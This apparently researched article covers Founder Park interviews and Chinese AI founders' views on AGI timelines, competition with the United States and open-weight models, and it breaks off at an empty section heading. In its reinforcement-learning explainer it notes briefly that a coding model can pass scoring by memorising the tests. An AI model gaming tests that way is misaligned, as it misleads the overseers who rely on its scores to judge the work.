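# GeekPark's Founder Park interviews and AGI Playground conference: what Chinese model builders say about AGI, the United States, open models and safety

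## What GeekPark, Founder Park and AGI Playground are

GeekPark (极客公园) is a Chinese technology media and events company. It publishes news and interviews and holds a general technology conference, the Innovation Festival, which predates the current wave of AI. It also runs Founder Park, a community and publication for people who start AI companies. Founder Park organises AGI Playground, a yearly conference that met in Beijing from 2023 to 2025 and in Singapore in August 2026. In these forums, and on panels that GeekPark's founder has chaired elsewhere, the heads of China's large-model companies have discussed how soon artificial general intelligence will arrive, how China compares with the United States, whether to release models openly and, less often, the risks of AI.

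GeekPark's founder, Zhang Peng (张鹏), does much of the interviewing himself. The chief executive of Zhipu, one of the best-known Chinese model companies, has the same name, written in the same characters, and the English-language newsletter Geopolitechs has translated both men. In *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, Zhipu's Zhang answers questions from Fang Sanwen, who founded the investors' site Xueqiu. *A conversation between 5 founders of leading Chinese AI startups* is a translation of a September 2024 panel at Alibaba Cloud's Apsara conference, moderated by GeekPark's Zhang, the "creator of Founder Park". Any mention of either man needs to include his company to avoid confusion.

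### What Founder Park publishes

Founder Park was publishing on the messaging app WeChat by the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out. Founder Park's *千人联名叫停 AI 研究？* (2023), an early article published on 29 March, covered the open letter in which Elon Musk and many others called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In the headline, Founder Park grants that the letter raises a good question but compares the letter to performance art. In the summary underneath, it calls the affair the first big public "farce" of the pre-AGI era.

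Two weeks later, Founder Park published an example of its most useful format. A host whom founders know talks with people who run companies, and readers get a written version afterwards. In *张鹏对谈王俊煜、李志飞* (2023), dated 12 April, Zhang Peng of GeekPark talks with Wang Junyu, founder of the app store Wandoujia, and Li Zhifei, founder of the voice-AI company Mobvoi, about how ChatGPT's plug-ins might upend the structure of the internet.

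Much of the rest is lighter or second-hand. Founder Park's *互联网惊现 AI 鬼城，上万 AI 发帖聊天，人类禁止入内，这一天终于来了* (2023) is a humorous tour of Chirper, a social network where only AI accounts may post. *信息爆炸的 10 篇 AGI 访谈，我们从中整理了 14 个关键问题* (2026), a GeekPark piece on the portal NetEase (网易), condenses ten interviews about AGI into fourteen questions. There is also a podcast.

Founder Park also does long group interviews. In spring 2025 its staff spoke to more than ten investment firms and turned the results into 网易's *中国 AI 投资人* (2026). The piece first ran on WeChat on 6 May 2025, and the site lists it as a 93-minute read. The editors arranged it under 25 questions, with several investors answering each in turn, and put the separate interviews in an online document library. This makes the answers easy to compare, but the main text doesn't show any conversation in its original order.

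### The companies and the vocabulary

A model builder is a company that trains its own large models rather than making products on top of other people's. Six Chinese model builders matter most for these conversations.

Zhipu came out of a Tsinghua University laboratory and makes the GLM models. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) names Tang Jie as Zhipu's founder and Yang Zhilin as chief executive of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Yan Junjie founded MiniMax, which makes text, speech, video and music models. Xue (2026), a MiniMax vice-president, gives the company's slogan as "Intelligence with Everyone". *两大AI“妖股”，杀回A 股* (2026), a GeekPark article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅), reports that Zhipu sells mainly to businesses, while MiniMax focuses more on consumers, has about 300 million users and earns more than 70 per cent of its revenue outside China.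 Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax the next day.

Jiang Daxin is StepFun's founder and chief executive. *AI让“想象力”变成“生产力* (崔, 2024) quotes him from the 2024 Apsara conference. Baichuan is Wang Xiaochuan's company; he earlier ran the search engine Sogou. Shengshu, founded by the Tsinghua professor Zhu Jun, is best known for generating video. A seventh company, DeepSeek, matters more as a subject of conversation than as a guest, because its cheap and capable models changed what everyone else thought worth doing.

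Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, but speakers set different standards for it. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the model company 01.AI, told 人民日报 (the People's Daily) that AGI would exceed any human being in overall intelligence, which is a far more demanding standard. *中国最敢烧钱的4个男人，开始正面交锋* (刘, 2026) describes Zhang Peng of Zhipu as regarding AGI as an engineering problem that people solve one line of code at a time. That view explains how he expects AGI to be built but gives no test for whether it has been achieved. Two founders who predict AGI in the same year may therefore be predicting different things.

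Reinforcement learning is a way of training a model by rewarding good results instead of having it imitate examples. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem. A checking program or a second model scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. It works best where a machine can easily check the answer, as in mathematics or programming, and is harder to apply where quality is a matter of taste. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, made the technique a central topic of discussion in September 2024, the month of the Apsara panel.

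An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, anyone can download and run. Users can also retrain it for their own purposes, and the company that released it cannot take it back. A closed model stays on its maker's computers, and customers reach it only through an app or a paid interface. Chinese speakers nearly always call open-weight models "open source" (开源), although the training data and much of the code usually remain private. Open models can be large and capable. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and 钛媒体's *对话叶奇意* reports that on some benchmarks it came close to the leading closed models or passed them. Hardly anyone could run a model that size at home, so in practice the download benefits companies and laboratories with powerful hardware.

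### AGI Playground from 2023 to 2026

AGI Playground was held in Beijing in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The organiser's description in *AGI Playground 2026 @Singapore*, an event listing on Visit Singapore, gives attendance at each as more than 1,500 "AI-native builders". This figure comes from an advertisement, and since it is the same round number for all three years, it seems more likely to be a minimum or a rough recollection than an actual count. Themes, programmes and speaker lists for those years are not readily available, so there is no documentary basis for saying that any particular model builder spoke in Beijing.

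The 2026 edition took place on 3 and 4 August at Gardens by the Bay in Singapore, with 400 to 500 seats. The organiser billed it as the conference's global debut. According to the listing, the event is for people who come to build, with no filler sessions and no "pay-to-play stages", meaning that speakers cannot buy a slot. The listing also advertises a "speaker and guest network" that includes OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and the robot maker Unitree. That network could include audience members or speakers from earlier years, so the listing is weak evidence that Moonshot or MiniMax spoke in Singapore.

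Founder Park's *全议程来了！景鲲、刘靖康、OpenAI、AMI Labs，还有50+投资机构，都在这里！* (2026), published a week before the opening, has different names in its headline. It leads with Jing Kun, founder of the AI-agent company Genspark, and Liu Jingkang, founder of the camera maker Insta360, followed by OpenAI, AMI Labs (the AI scientist Yann LeCun's research start-up) and more than fifty investment firms. The headline includes no Chinese model builder and does not mention safety.

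Some of what happened in Singapore suggests that the stage has passed from the people who train models to those who use and fund them, though the line between the two groups is blurred. At a session called Founder Show, ten young companies each had fifteen minutes to present their product, then took questions from a panel. Founder Park's account, 网易's *今年 AGI 大会上，这 10 个创业团队最受关注* (2026), opens with the question of what a start-up can still do while large models swallow everything. One presenter, Pascal Hu of EigenFlux, had been in charge of large-model training at MiniMax and was now building a network through which AI agents find and message one another. Another of the ten, the interactive-video company behind Tap8, still does further training on a language model of its own.

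The investors had reached a similar view a year earlier. The 2025 interviews on 网易 open with several unattributed remarks, including one that models are not suited to venture capital because DeepSeek has already taught everyone how to make them. The editors themselves add that Manus, a Chinese AI agent that drew worldwide attention that spring, had proved that applications are Chinese companies' home ground.

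The shift is not established for AGI Playground itself, because without the Beijing programmes there is no baseline for comparison. The 2026 conference also moved abroad and had less than a third of the seats, so a different line-up may owe more to location than to any change in the industry. And Founder Park was never only about model builders. Its April 2023 conversation on plug-ins was already about what others could do with OpenAI's product.

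A larger Beijing event is a useful comparison because there is a record of how its guests changed. 每日经济新闻's *AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (2026) follows the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. In 2023 the stars were Sam Altman of OpenAI and the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In 2024 they were the founders and technical heads of Chinese model companies, and Yang Zhilin needed staff to get him through the crowd. In 2025 the main attraction was Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree. In 2026 the organisers put forward world models, systems that predict how a physical scene will change, and Zhu Jun of Shengshu was on the opening panel. Attention at this conference did move away from language-model founders after 2024, but it moved to robots and then world models rather than to app makers and investors.

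The model builders still speak in public. On 10 January 2026, two days after its share listing, Zhipu held its own summit, AGI-Next, with Tsinghua. ChinaTalk reports that Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin gave keynotes there alongside leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent. A company that can draw an audience to its own event has less need of GeekPark's, which seems to explain the Singapore headline at least as well as any loss of interest in models.

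### How far to trust the record

Founder Park's staff wrote up only some of their investor interviews, those suitable for publication, according to the introduction to the series on 网易. The introduction doesn't give the reasons the others were unsuitable, which could include confidential deal details, political sensitivity or dullness. A published statement is decent evidence that the speaker was content to have said it, but the absence of any mention of American chip controls or the dangers of AI is much weaker evidence that the subject never came up.

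Article dates can also mislead, because many of the articles are easiest to find as copies that appeared on Chinese portals on 28 and 29 September 2026. These were apparently posted in bulk, since the copies of the pause-letter article and the plug-in conversation went up on the portal Sina 22 seconds apart. Both copies show September 2026 at the top and the original WeChat date in a line beneath the summary. Anyone who misses that line will date an opinion from spring 2023 three and a half years too late, after the arrival of reasoning models and DeepSeek's rise. Founder Park released the 2026 conference agenda as a strip of pictures, so a text search for a speaker's name will not find it.

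English readers depend on a handful of translators. Geopolitechs and ChinaTalk pick the events with the most famous people, and the two big panels they chose were hosted by Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu, not Founder Park. So what founders said to Founder Park's own audience is less likely to be available in English.

Founder Park wants founders to come back. Its report on the Singapore pitches, published on 网易, invites AI teams and offers them press coverage, distribution through its community and introductions to early users. It therefore has little reason to press guests on difficult questions. Its interviews are likely to be strong on how founders reason about products and technology, where host and guest both gain from detail, and weak on anything founders would rather avoid.

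GeekPark can still write critically about these companies. Its May 2026 article on 虎嗅 calls Zhipu and MiniMax "monster stocks" in the headline and compares their 2025 revenues, 724 million and 543 million yuan, with annualised revenue of more than 47 billion dollars at the American company Anthropic. But that was a reporter's article, not an interview with anyone from the companies. The same article also shows that the guests' incentives have changed. Zhipu's share price moved within a 30 per cent range on a single day that month, and an executive of a listed company with such volatile shares has to weigh an offhand remark about AGI quite differently from the founder of a private company in 2023.

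It is unclear whether GeekPark, or any fund with ties to it, owns shares in the companies it interviews. Such a stake would be a more serious conflict of interest than wanting the companies' goodwill, and the lack of a disclosure beside an interview doesn't prove that no such stake exists.

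## How close the founders think AGI is, and what they expect to get there

The fullest record of Chinese founders reasoning about AGI comes from a September 2024 panel at Alibaba Cloud's Apsara conference, which Zhang Peng of GeekPark chaired, although GeekPark did not run the event. The Geopolitechs translation mentions five founders in its title, but only three guests speak: Jiang Daxin of StepFun, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Zhu Jun, who took part as Shengshu's chief scientist. OpenAI had released o1 the week before, and most of the conversation was about what it meant. 网易's *o1发布后，信息量最大的圆桌对话* (2026), a late re-post of a Chinese article on the panel, describes it in the headline as the most informative roundtable since o1 came out.

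Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, had said earlier that the AGI transformation was still at an early stage, according to Cui's report for Science and Technology Daily. He expected the next models to need broader knowledge and more layered reasoning, and said competing at the frontier would cost billions or tens of billions of dollars.

Zhang then asked his three guests whether progress towards AGI had sped up or slowed down over the previous 18 months. All of them said it had sped up. Their agreement is weak evidence, since Alibaba Cloud rents out computing power and the guests ran companies that depended on investors' faith in the technology, but their reasons are more useful.

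### What each guest took from o1

Jiang divided the path to AGI into three phases (simulating the world, exploring it and summarising it) and matched a recent event to each. For simulation he chose OpenAI's GPT-4o, because it combined text, images and sound in one model, replacing separate models for seeing, drawing and listening. For exploration he chose Tesla's FSD V12, a driving system in which one large model turns sensor input directly into control of the car.

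For summarising he chose o1. Jiang borrowed psychology's distinction between System 1, fast and instinctive thought, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. GPT-4 could break a problem into steps, he said, but it followed a single straight path. o1 could try several paths, notice a mistake and go back. He also saw in it a first attempt to make reinforcement learning general. DeepMind's earlier successes had each covered one task, such as playing Go. (Jiang also counted AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, among the successes of reinforcement learning, but AlphaFold learned mainly from known structures.)

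Jiang did not know whether models would have to keep growing. Many people in the field believed that extra size brought little benefit beyond about a trillion parameters. If reinforcement learning made larger models worthwhile again, parameters and data would increase together. Training computation is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so doubling both would quadruple it. That would be a problem for companies that, according to Jiang, already found GPUs painfully expensive.

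Yang expected progress to come almost entirely from scaling. He argued that it was the only approach that had worked consistently in seventy or eighty years of AI research, and that adding computing power leads to breakthroughs. By 2024 people worried that this was ending, because models had already been trained on the best text on the internet. Yang thought o1 largely removed that worry by showing that a laboratory could also scale reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training material. He thought this would decide whether AI raises productivity by 5 or 10 per cent or multiplies GDP by ten. He admitted that o1's gains were less regular than GPT-4's, and he did not estimate how likely the tenfold increase was.

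Zhu used a five-step scale:

- L1, chatbots, such as the original ChatGPT
- L2, reasoners, which solve complex problems
- L3, agents, which "interact with and change the physical world"
- L4, innovators, which discover and create new knowledge
- L5, organisers, which coordinate the work of whole systems

The scale closely follows one OpenAI was using internally, as Bloomberg reported in July 2024. But OpenAI's third level requires only software that acts on a user's behalf, while Zhu's involves the physical world, so a program that books flights or writes code would meet OpenAI's definition but arguably not Zhu's. Zhu added that every level has a narrow form and a general one, and he placed o1 at L2 only on some specific tasks.

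The three agreed that o1 was important but differed over what was still missing. Jiang wanted a single model that both understands and generates images and video, which could serve as a robot's brain. Yang and Zhu thought the remaining work lay mostly in reinforcement learning, though only Zhu explained why it might be hard.

### Why a proof is easier to reward than a drive across town

Zhang asked whether o1's gains would spread beyond the tasks where it already excelled. Zhu said he saw no clear path yet. For many things people want from AI, nobody knows how to write the scoring rule that reinforcement learning needs.

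An example of the easy case is proving, in the language of a proof checker, that two odd numbers always add up to an even one. A proof checker is a program that tests each line of a proof against the rules of logic.

1. The model writes sixteen attempts. A good one calls the numbers 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, adds them to get 2a + 2b + 2, and rewrites this as 2(a + b + 1), which is even.
2. The checker accepts four attempts and rejects twelve. Accepted attempts score 1 and the rest score 0, so the average is 0.25.
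3. The training procedure compares each attempt with the average. The accepted ones stand 0.75 above it and the rejected ones 0.25 below.
4. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that the first kind of attempt becomes more likely and the second kind less likely.

Nobody has to read any of the sixteen, and the same loop can run on a million theorems. Code works in much the same way. If the task is to write a function that sorts a list, a test program feeds in 3, 1, 2 and checks that the output is 1, 2, 3. The score is a little less trustworthy than a proof checker's, because a model can pass by memorising the tests, but a programmer can add more tests.

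Suppose a car is stuck behind a parked lorry, with a cyclist coming the other way. It can wait 40 seconds safely, or pull out now, lose only 5 seconds and run a 1 in 10,000 risk of a collision. A simple rule would subtract one point for each second of delay and W points for a collision. Waiting scores −40, and pulling out scores −5 − W/10,000 on average, so pulling out scores higher whenever W is below 350,000. The traffic data doesn't supply W, so somebody has to decide how many seconds of other people's time a cyclist's safety is worth, and then do the same for passenger comfort, courtesy and the impatient driver behind. The result of a single drive hardly helps either, because the reckless choice avoids a collision 9,999 times out of 10,000.

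Creative work doesn't even have an agreed list of things to count. Suppose ten readers compare two endings of a story and six prefer the sad one. A developer can train a second model to predict such votes and use its predictions as the reward. The writing model then learns to produce what the second model predicts those ten readers would like, including long sentences if they tend to favor them. Another ten readers might have preferred the other ending.

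Zhu said that deciding what to score is another difficulty, even in mathematics. A developer can score only the final answer, or can score each step of the reasoning, which researchers call process supervision. For a twenty-step solution, process supervision takes twenty labels instead of one, and experts have to write them. Scoring only the answer is cheaper, but it rewards a solution that goes wrong at step six and reaches the right number by luck.

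He hoped better simulators would shorten the work. He described four-legged robots that had once needed manual tuning for each environment but, after large-scale training on synthetic data, could cross varied terrain with one set of strategies. This is a fair example of progress. However, walking is one of the easier parts of the problem, because a simulator can detect when a robot has fallen over but can't determine what W should be.

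### The 18-month forecasts

Near the end, Zhang asked each guest what he hoped to see in the next 18 months, a period that ended in March 2026.

Zhu hoped "to see L3 AGI in action", with AI moving from copilot to autopilot in certain scenarios. He also said that L4 breakthroughs in scientific discovery were likely, although the necessary abilities were still scattered and needed a system to integrate them. He was more cautious when he summed up, and spoke of significant advances "at least at L3, and perhaps even early signs of L4".

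The introduction to the Geopolitechs translation reports only that Zhu believed an L4 breakthrough could happen within 18 months. That is a stronger claim than his summing-up, though no stronger than what he had said a moment earlier. Cui has nearly the same sentence as the introduction, so the stronger claim also circulated in Chinese. The summing-up is the better statement to judge him by because it separates what he was confident of from what he thought possible, though it is also much easier to satisfy.

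Yang said that what the translation calls open reinforcement learning is "likely the last major problem to solve" on the way to AGI. In this approach, a system interacts with users in real environments, plans for itself and completes tasks. When Zhang pressed him on whether a breakthrough would come within 18 months, he replied, "Absolutely. In AI, 18 months is a long time."

Jiang spoke of what he was looking forward to, namely reinforcement learning that generalises further and the combined vision model, and committed himself to neither. None of the three named a year for AGI. (Nor did any of them bring up its risks.)

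### How the forecasts turned out

Agents had become a product category within six months. On 13 March 2025, a week after the launch of Manus, GeekPark held a two-hour livestream about them. Its guest Li Bojie, chief scientist of the agent company Pine AI, wrote up the discussion in 01.me's *AI Agent, Destined to Explode?!* (2025), which divides agents into two types. "Compiled" agents, such as those built with Dify, follow a workflow set in advance. Only "interpreted" agents, such as Manus, work out the next step as they go, which is what Yang had described.

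These agents were still poor at whole jobs. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent achieved this on 2.5 per cent of projects. Agents were much better at coding, where "autopilot in certain scenarios" was a reasonable description by March 2026. Zhu's L3 had therefore arrived for some software work, but it had not arrived in any general form in the physical sense he gave it.

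His "early signs of L4" appeared almost a year ahead of his deadline. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and an automatic evaluator scores them, had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method, from 1969, needed 49. This is new knowledge, though on a small scale, and it came from the kind of task a machine can score.

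Yang's forecast is harder to judge. Reinforcement learning did move beyond pure mathematics to tasks that involve tools and many steps. Moonshot also worked on how to score answers, and its July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 describes a model that judges its own answers against written criteria when no program can check them. Whether that is the breakthrough he promised depends on how broadly one defines "open". Not everyone in his field accepted the second half of his claim, about the last major problem. The Longport summary of Zhipu's AGI-Next summit in January 2026 mentions a possible paradigm shift led by universities around 2026, and urges spending on new paradigms that may fail. People would have little reason to look for another paradigm if they thought only one problem remained.

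OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within days posts announcing the arrival of AGI had filled Chinese social media. 爱范儿's *GPT-6 发布后，OpenAI 又自曝「外星思维」，AGI 真的来了？* (2026) describes one camp convinced that AGI had arrived and another that thought this conclusion much too hasty.

L4 was less open to dispute. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how well computers can approximate hard optimisation tasks, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction, which is what an innovator in Zhu's sense does. The proof came about seven months after Zhu's deadline, but he had promised only early signs by then.

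Agents improved too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports Remote Labor Index scores of about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. A rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in thirteen months is very fast, and it came on freelance projects, the kind of work for which Zhu thought rewards were hard to define. On these figures, Yang's optimism looks more justified than it did in March, although the best agent still fell short of the professional standard on more than half the projects.

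The role of robots remains unsettled. On 23 October 2026 Zhang Peng of Zhipu joined a panel in Beijing with executives from the robot company Galbot (银河通用) and two other firms. Jiazi Guangnian, the media company whose founder chaired the panel, asked in its headline whether large language models will swallow the models that control robots. If so, Yang's route through language and reinforcement learning will have been enough; otherwise, Jiang was right to treat exploring the world separately.

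### Other dates, from other stages

No transcript of an AGI Playground talk is readily available for any year from 2023 to 2026, so no forecast from the conference can be attributed to a speaker. The dated statements by other Chinese model builders come from other organisations' events.

In December 2024, Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI said AGI was about seven years away, which points to late 2031. He was speaking at the T-EDGE conference, held by the business publication TMTPost, as reported by Sun (2024) in *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee*. His forecast is compatible with Zhu's talk of L4 in 18 months, though it sounds far more cautious. If Lee was using the demanding standard he gave the People's Daily, a machine could prove famous theorems in 2026 and still be years short of meeting it.

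Yan Junjie of MiniMax gave no date for AGI, but he said it was bound to come in a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to TMTPOST's *AI Will Become More Accessible, and AGI Is Inevitable, Says MiniMax CEO* (2025). He expected different models to keep different strengths and to work together as teams of agents. In the speech, which MiniMax (2025) published as "Everyone's AI", Yan also looked back on fifteen years in the field, starting when he was one of China's first doctoral students in deep learning. No event could disprove his claim that AGI is inevitable, so it is better evidence of his commitment than of when he expects AGI to arrive.

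### The case for ignoring the date

Few of Founder Park's headlines are about when AGI will come. After ChatGPT took off, Founder Park talked to large-model founders about opportunities for entrepreneurs in China. Around the start of 2025, Zhang Peng of GeekPark spoke with the investor Wang Hua and the founders Yuan Jinhui and Hu Xiuhan. According to the Founder Park headline, their advice for the year was to keep moving forward, even at a crawl, because staying alive matters most.

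There is good reason for this attitude, since a start-up fails when its money runs out, even if its founder is right about AGI. Somebody who knew in September 2024 that reinforcement learning would scale still had to find a product, a price and customers. A rival who had never thought about AGI but already had the customers could buy access to the same improved models a few weeks later, so the benefit of better models goes mostly to whoever already has users. Lee drew the practical conclusion in the speech in which he gave his seven-year estimate. He said good models had become cheap enough for applications to flourish in 2025, and Sun quotes him refusing to "blindly burn money on unprofitable traffic".

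Even Yang accepted part of this at Apsara. When Zhang asked what he would look at as an investor, Yang said he would first ask whether a product meets a real need, which he said is not specific to AI. He would then ask whether it offers something ChatGPT does not, and finally whether its market would grow or shrink as the models improved. His example of a shrinking market was prompt engineering, or wording requests so that a model understands them.

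That last test is a problem for the product-first view, because applying it requires an opinion about how fast models will improve and in what direction. A company that sells a remedy for a weakness in today's models has a business only as long as the weakness lasts. The founder can safely ignore the forecasts if that is five years, but if it is 18 months, the forecast matters more than the product plan. Yang's own method was to assess the newest technology and work backwards to the product. He expected slow, deliberate models to turn chat windows into something more like an assistant that works on its own for a while, which is roughly what Manus offered six months later.

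## Competition with the United States and the case for open models

Since 2023 the founders of Chinese model companies have mostly said they are behind the leading American laboratories, but they disagree about whether the gap is shrinking and whether giving models away helps. The 2024 Apsara panel is the only readily available text in which they discuss this with GeekPark, so the evidence for other years comes from lecture slides, newspaper interviews and other organisations' events.

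### The distance to OpenAI, year by year

In his lecture slides *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM* (Tang, 2023), Zhipu's founder Tang Jie wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had exposed a generational gap (代差) in Chinese research on large models. The slides also list WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model from 2021 with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. WuDao used only some of its parameters on each word, so the comparison overstates its effective size, but size had clearly not been enough to prevent the gap.

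Yang Zhilin of Moonshot gave two long interviews in February 2024, the first to the publication Overseas Unicorn (on 21 February, according to ChinaTalk) and the second to Tencent News. The second appeared on 29 February, soon after OpenAI had shown its video model Sora and while Chinese companies were still trying to match GPT-4. Yang called the Chinese companies' lag an objective fact that would last for some time. He also thought it might already be shrinking, because progress in any technology eventually slows and lets followers gain ground. He said the top Chinese companies might lead in some areas in two or three years.

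He did not expect GPUs to be a major bottleneck for the next year or two. Their price had been changing daily, he said, but supply had improved.

Seven months later, at Apsara, Jiang Daxin of StepFun told Zhang Peng of GeekPark that computing power was a major challenge. Geopolitechs translates his company's private joke as "Without GPUs, there's no love. With GPUs, love becomes expensive." The biggest companies were spending tens of billions of dollars a year, and Jiang expected that fewer and fewer others could compete. Models like o1 increased the need for computing power, because they use more of it on every question and reinforcement learning never runs out of material to train on.

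Yang set a narrow goal at the same event. Asked what he would have to show within three months, he said Moonshot wanted to lead the world in "at least one or two key areas", without naming them. Soon afterwards, in November 2024, Moonshot introduced k0-math, a model for mathematical reasoning. It beat the two public versions of o1 on four sets of exam-style problems but did not lead on two harder, competition-level sets, where it reached 90 and 83 per cent of the score of o1-mini, the smaller version.

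The claims grew bolder in 2025, when MiniMax said that training its M1 model had cost 200 times less than training GPT-4 (Sternlicht, 2025, *China's MiniMax debuts M1 AI model that it says costs 200x less*). The comparison favors MiniMax because the figure of about $535,000 in its technical report covers only the reinforcement-learning stage, which started from a model MiniMax had already built. The usual estimate for GPT-4, more than $100 million, covers all of its training. GPT-4 was also two years old by then.

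In July, Zhipu announced that GLM-4.5 ranked third in the world and first among open models. Liu and Hu explain in *科技观察:智谱GLM-4.5,这款国产旗舰大模型开源成全球焦点* that the ranking was based on average scores across twelve benchmarks that the development team had chosen.

### Can efficiency make up for fewer chips?

Tang was much less cheerful at Zhipu's AGI-Next summit in January 2026. He said open releases had made some people think China had overtaken America, but that the gap "might still be widening", in ChinaTalk's translation. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) has the milder "may not have narrowed". ChinaTalk's text contains both ideas, one sentence apart, so the translators probably chose different parts of the same remark.

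Tang warned that a ranking of open models leaves out most of the best American models, which are closed. Even a ranking of all released models leaves out whatever the American laboratories are using internally. A Chinese company can therefore top a ranking of open models without having gained on its real competitors. Tang's own company had made such a claim about open models six months earlier, which makes his warning more credible.

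The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked the panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thought the probability was quite high. He said Chinese teams reproduce a discovery quickly and often improve on it, as they had with electric cars. But he wanted to see progress on lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and more people willing to try unproven ideas. He had earlier named OpenAI when asked which company would lead the next big change in method.

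Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said 20 per cent and called that very optimistic. He estimated that America had ten to a hundred times as much computing power, and said his team used most of its own to meet delivery commitments.

Serving customers widens the gap in computing power available for research. Suppose an American laboratory has 100 units of computing power and a Chinese one has 10, and each needs 8 to serve its customers. The American laboratory has 92 left for research and the Chinese one has 2, so a tenfold difference in total computing power becomes a 46-fold difference in what is left for experiments. American laboratories also have more customers to serve, which makes the real ratio smaller, but the gap still widens.

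If the Chinese researchers find a way to train models with a third of the compute, their 2 units can do the work of 6. But if they publish the method, the laboratory with 92 units can use it too. The gap narrows only if the method stays private for a while, or if most of the richer laboratory's extra experiments are useless. Lin suspected that many of them were, saying that rich companies waste GPUs while poor ones have to design their algorithms and infrastructure together.

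Yang's keynote at the summit included an example of how training methods spread. Moonshot had used Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training, to get twice as much training benefit from each piece of text. Keller Jordan, who introduced Muon publicly in 2024, later joined OpenAI.

Yan Junjie of MiniMax took the opposite view later that month. In an interview with Yang Shasha, *MiniMax稀宇科技创始人闫俊杰接受《环球时报》独家专访* (2026), he said he did not see computing power or data as the obstacle, because innovation could get around both. His example was M2, a model with 230 billion parameters that uses only 10 billion of them at a time. He said it matched the top models in programming and tool use at a tenth of the price. Asked about the 20 per cent estimate, he gave no number and named talent as the industry's highest barrier. He accepted that the most important discoveries had come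 from abroad, but thought the gap was smaller in images, video and sound, where OpenAI had started later.

The state-run Global Times published the interview a week after Yan spoke at a meeting with China's premier and only weeks after his company listed its shares. Few executives would say at such a time that a shortage of chips was holding them back. The low price Yan cited is good evidence that MiniMax can run a capable model cheaply, but it doesn't address Lin's worry about having enough chips left over to invent the next one.

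Another possible reason the followers are so quick is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Zhipu (known internationally as Z.ai), MiniMax, Alibaba and DeepSeek of "illicit" distillation. If the Chinese companies relied on it heavily, their low costs leave out the cost of the American models they learned from, and their progress would slow if they lost access to those models. But Anthropic is a competitor, and its accusation doesn't establish how much of any model's ability came from distillation.

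### What a company gains by giving its model away

By September 2025, Zhipu, Baichuan, MiniMax, StepFun and Moonshot were all making open-weight models, according to The Wire China (2025). The founders' reasons are adoption, help from outside developers, trust abroad and recruitment.

Adoption is the most visible benefit of open models. At AGI-Next, Lin explained why Alibaba released a 1.8-billion-parameter model in 2023. His team had built it for internal experiments, and he thought it was almost unusable. But a younger colleague pointed out that many students could not afford to run experiments on the 7-billion-parameter version and that a smaller one would help them graduate on time. Phone makers then asked for a size in between. A Korean team told Lin they had not used Qwen because it did not understand Korean, and friends in Pakistan asked for Urdu. Qwen3 supports 119 languages and dialects.

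Businesses adopt open models too. In March 2026, the investor Tomasz Tunguz described how the American company Cursor had built its coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. He judged the resulting model nearly as good as the best models, at an eighth of the price. At the time, the leading American open models were eight months old on average, compared with seven weeks for the leading Chinese ones.

Tunguz also writes that Chinese open models rose from 1.2 per cent of global AI usage in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent by the end of 2025, which overstates their share. The numbers match a December 2025 study by OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models. The study counted only OpenRouter's own traffic, so it excludes questions typed into the ChatGPT app, for example. Even within that traffic, Chinese open models reached nearly 30 per cent only in their best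 weeks and averaged about 13 per cent over the year.

Outside developers find faults in open models. Users noticed that when Qwen's image editor removed a person from a photograph, the rest of the picture moved slightly, which ruins the result for precise work. Lin said his team would never have thought of this, and they concentrated on fixing it in the next version. Tang's users complained that GLM-4.5 could not write a working version of the game Plants vs. Zombies, so Zhipu collected programming environments and used them for reinforcement learning. A company with a closed model also hears complaints, but it doesn't have outsiders retraining the model for their own purposes and publishing what they learn.

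Open release probably does more for trust in Chinese companies than in American ones. A European bank may refuse to send its customers' records to a server in Beijing. If it can run the model on its own machines, it keeps the records, and the developer cannot cut it off or raise the price. Yan told the Global Times that open release had brought Chinese models attention and trust around the world. Kai-Fu Lee's company, 01.AI, adapts open models for business clients, who keep control of their data, according to a Chinese account on Tencent News of his November 2025 interview with Bloomberg. In the interview, Lee contrasted American companies, each hoping to reach AGI first and take all the profit, with Chinese ones that build on a shared platform.

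DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work, and that openness makes a company more attractive to join. This would matter to Yan, who has about 400 staff and no stars from Silicon Valley. The evidence for this benefit is weaker than for the others, because DeepSeek also had good results, which attract good engineers too.

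### What it costs

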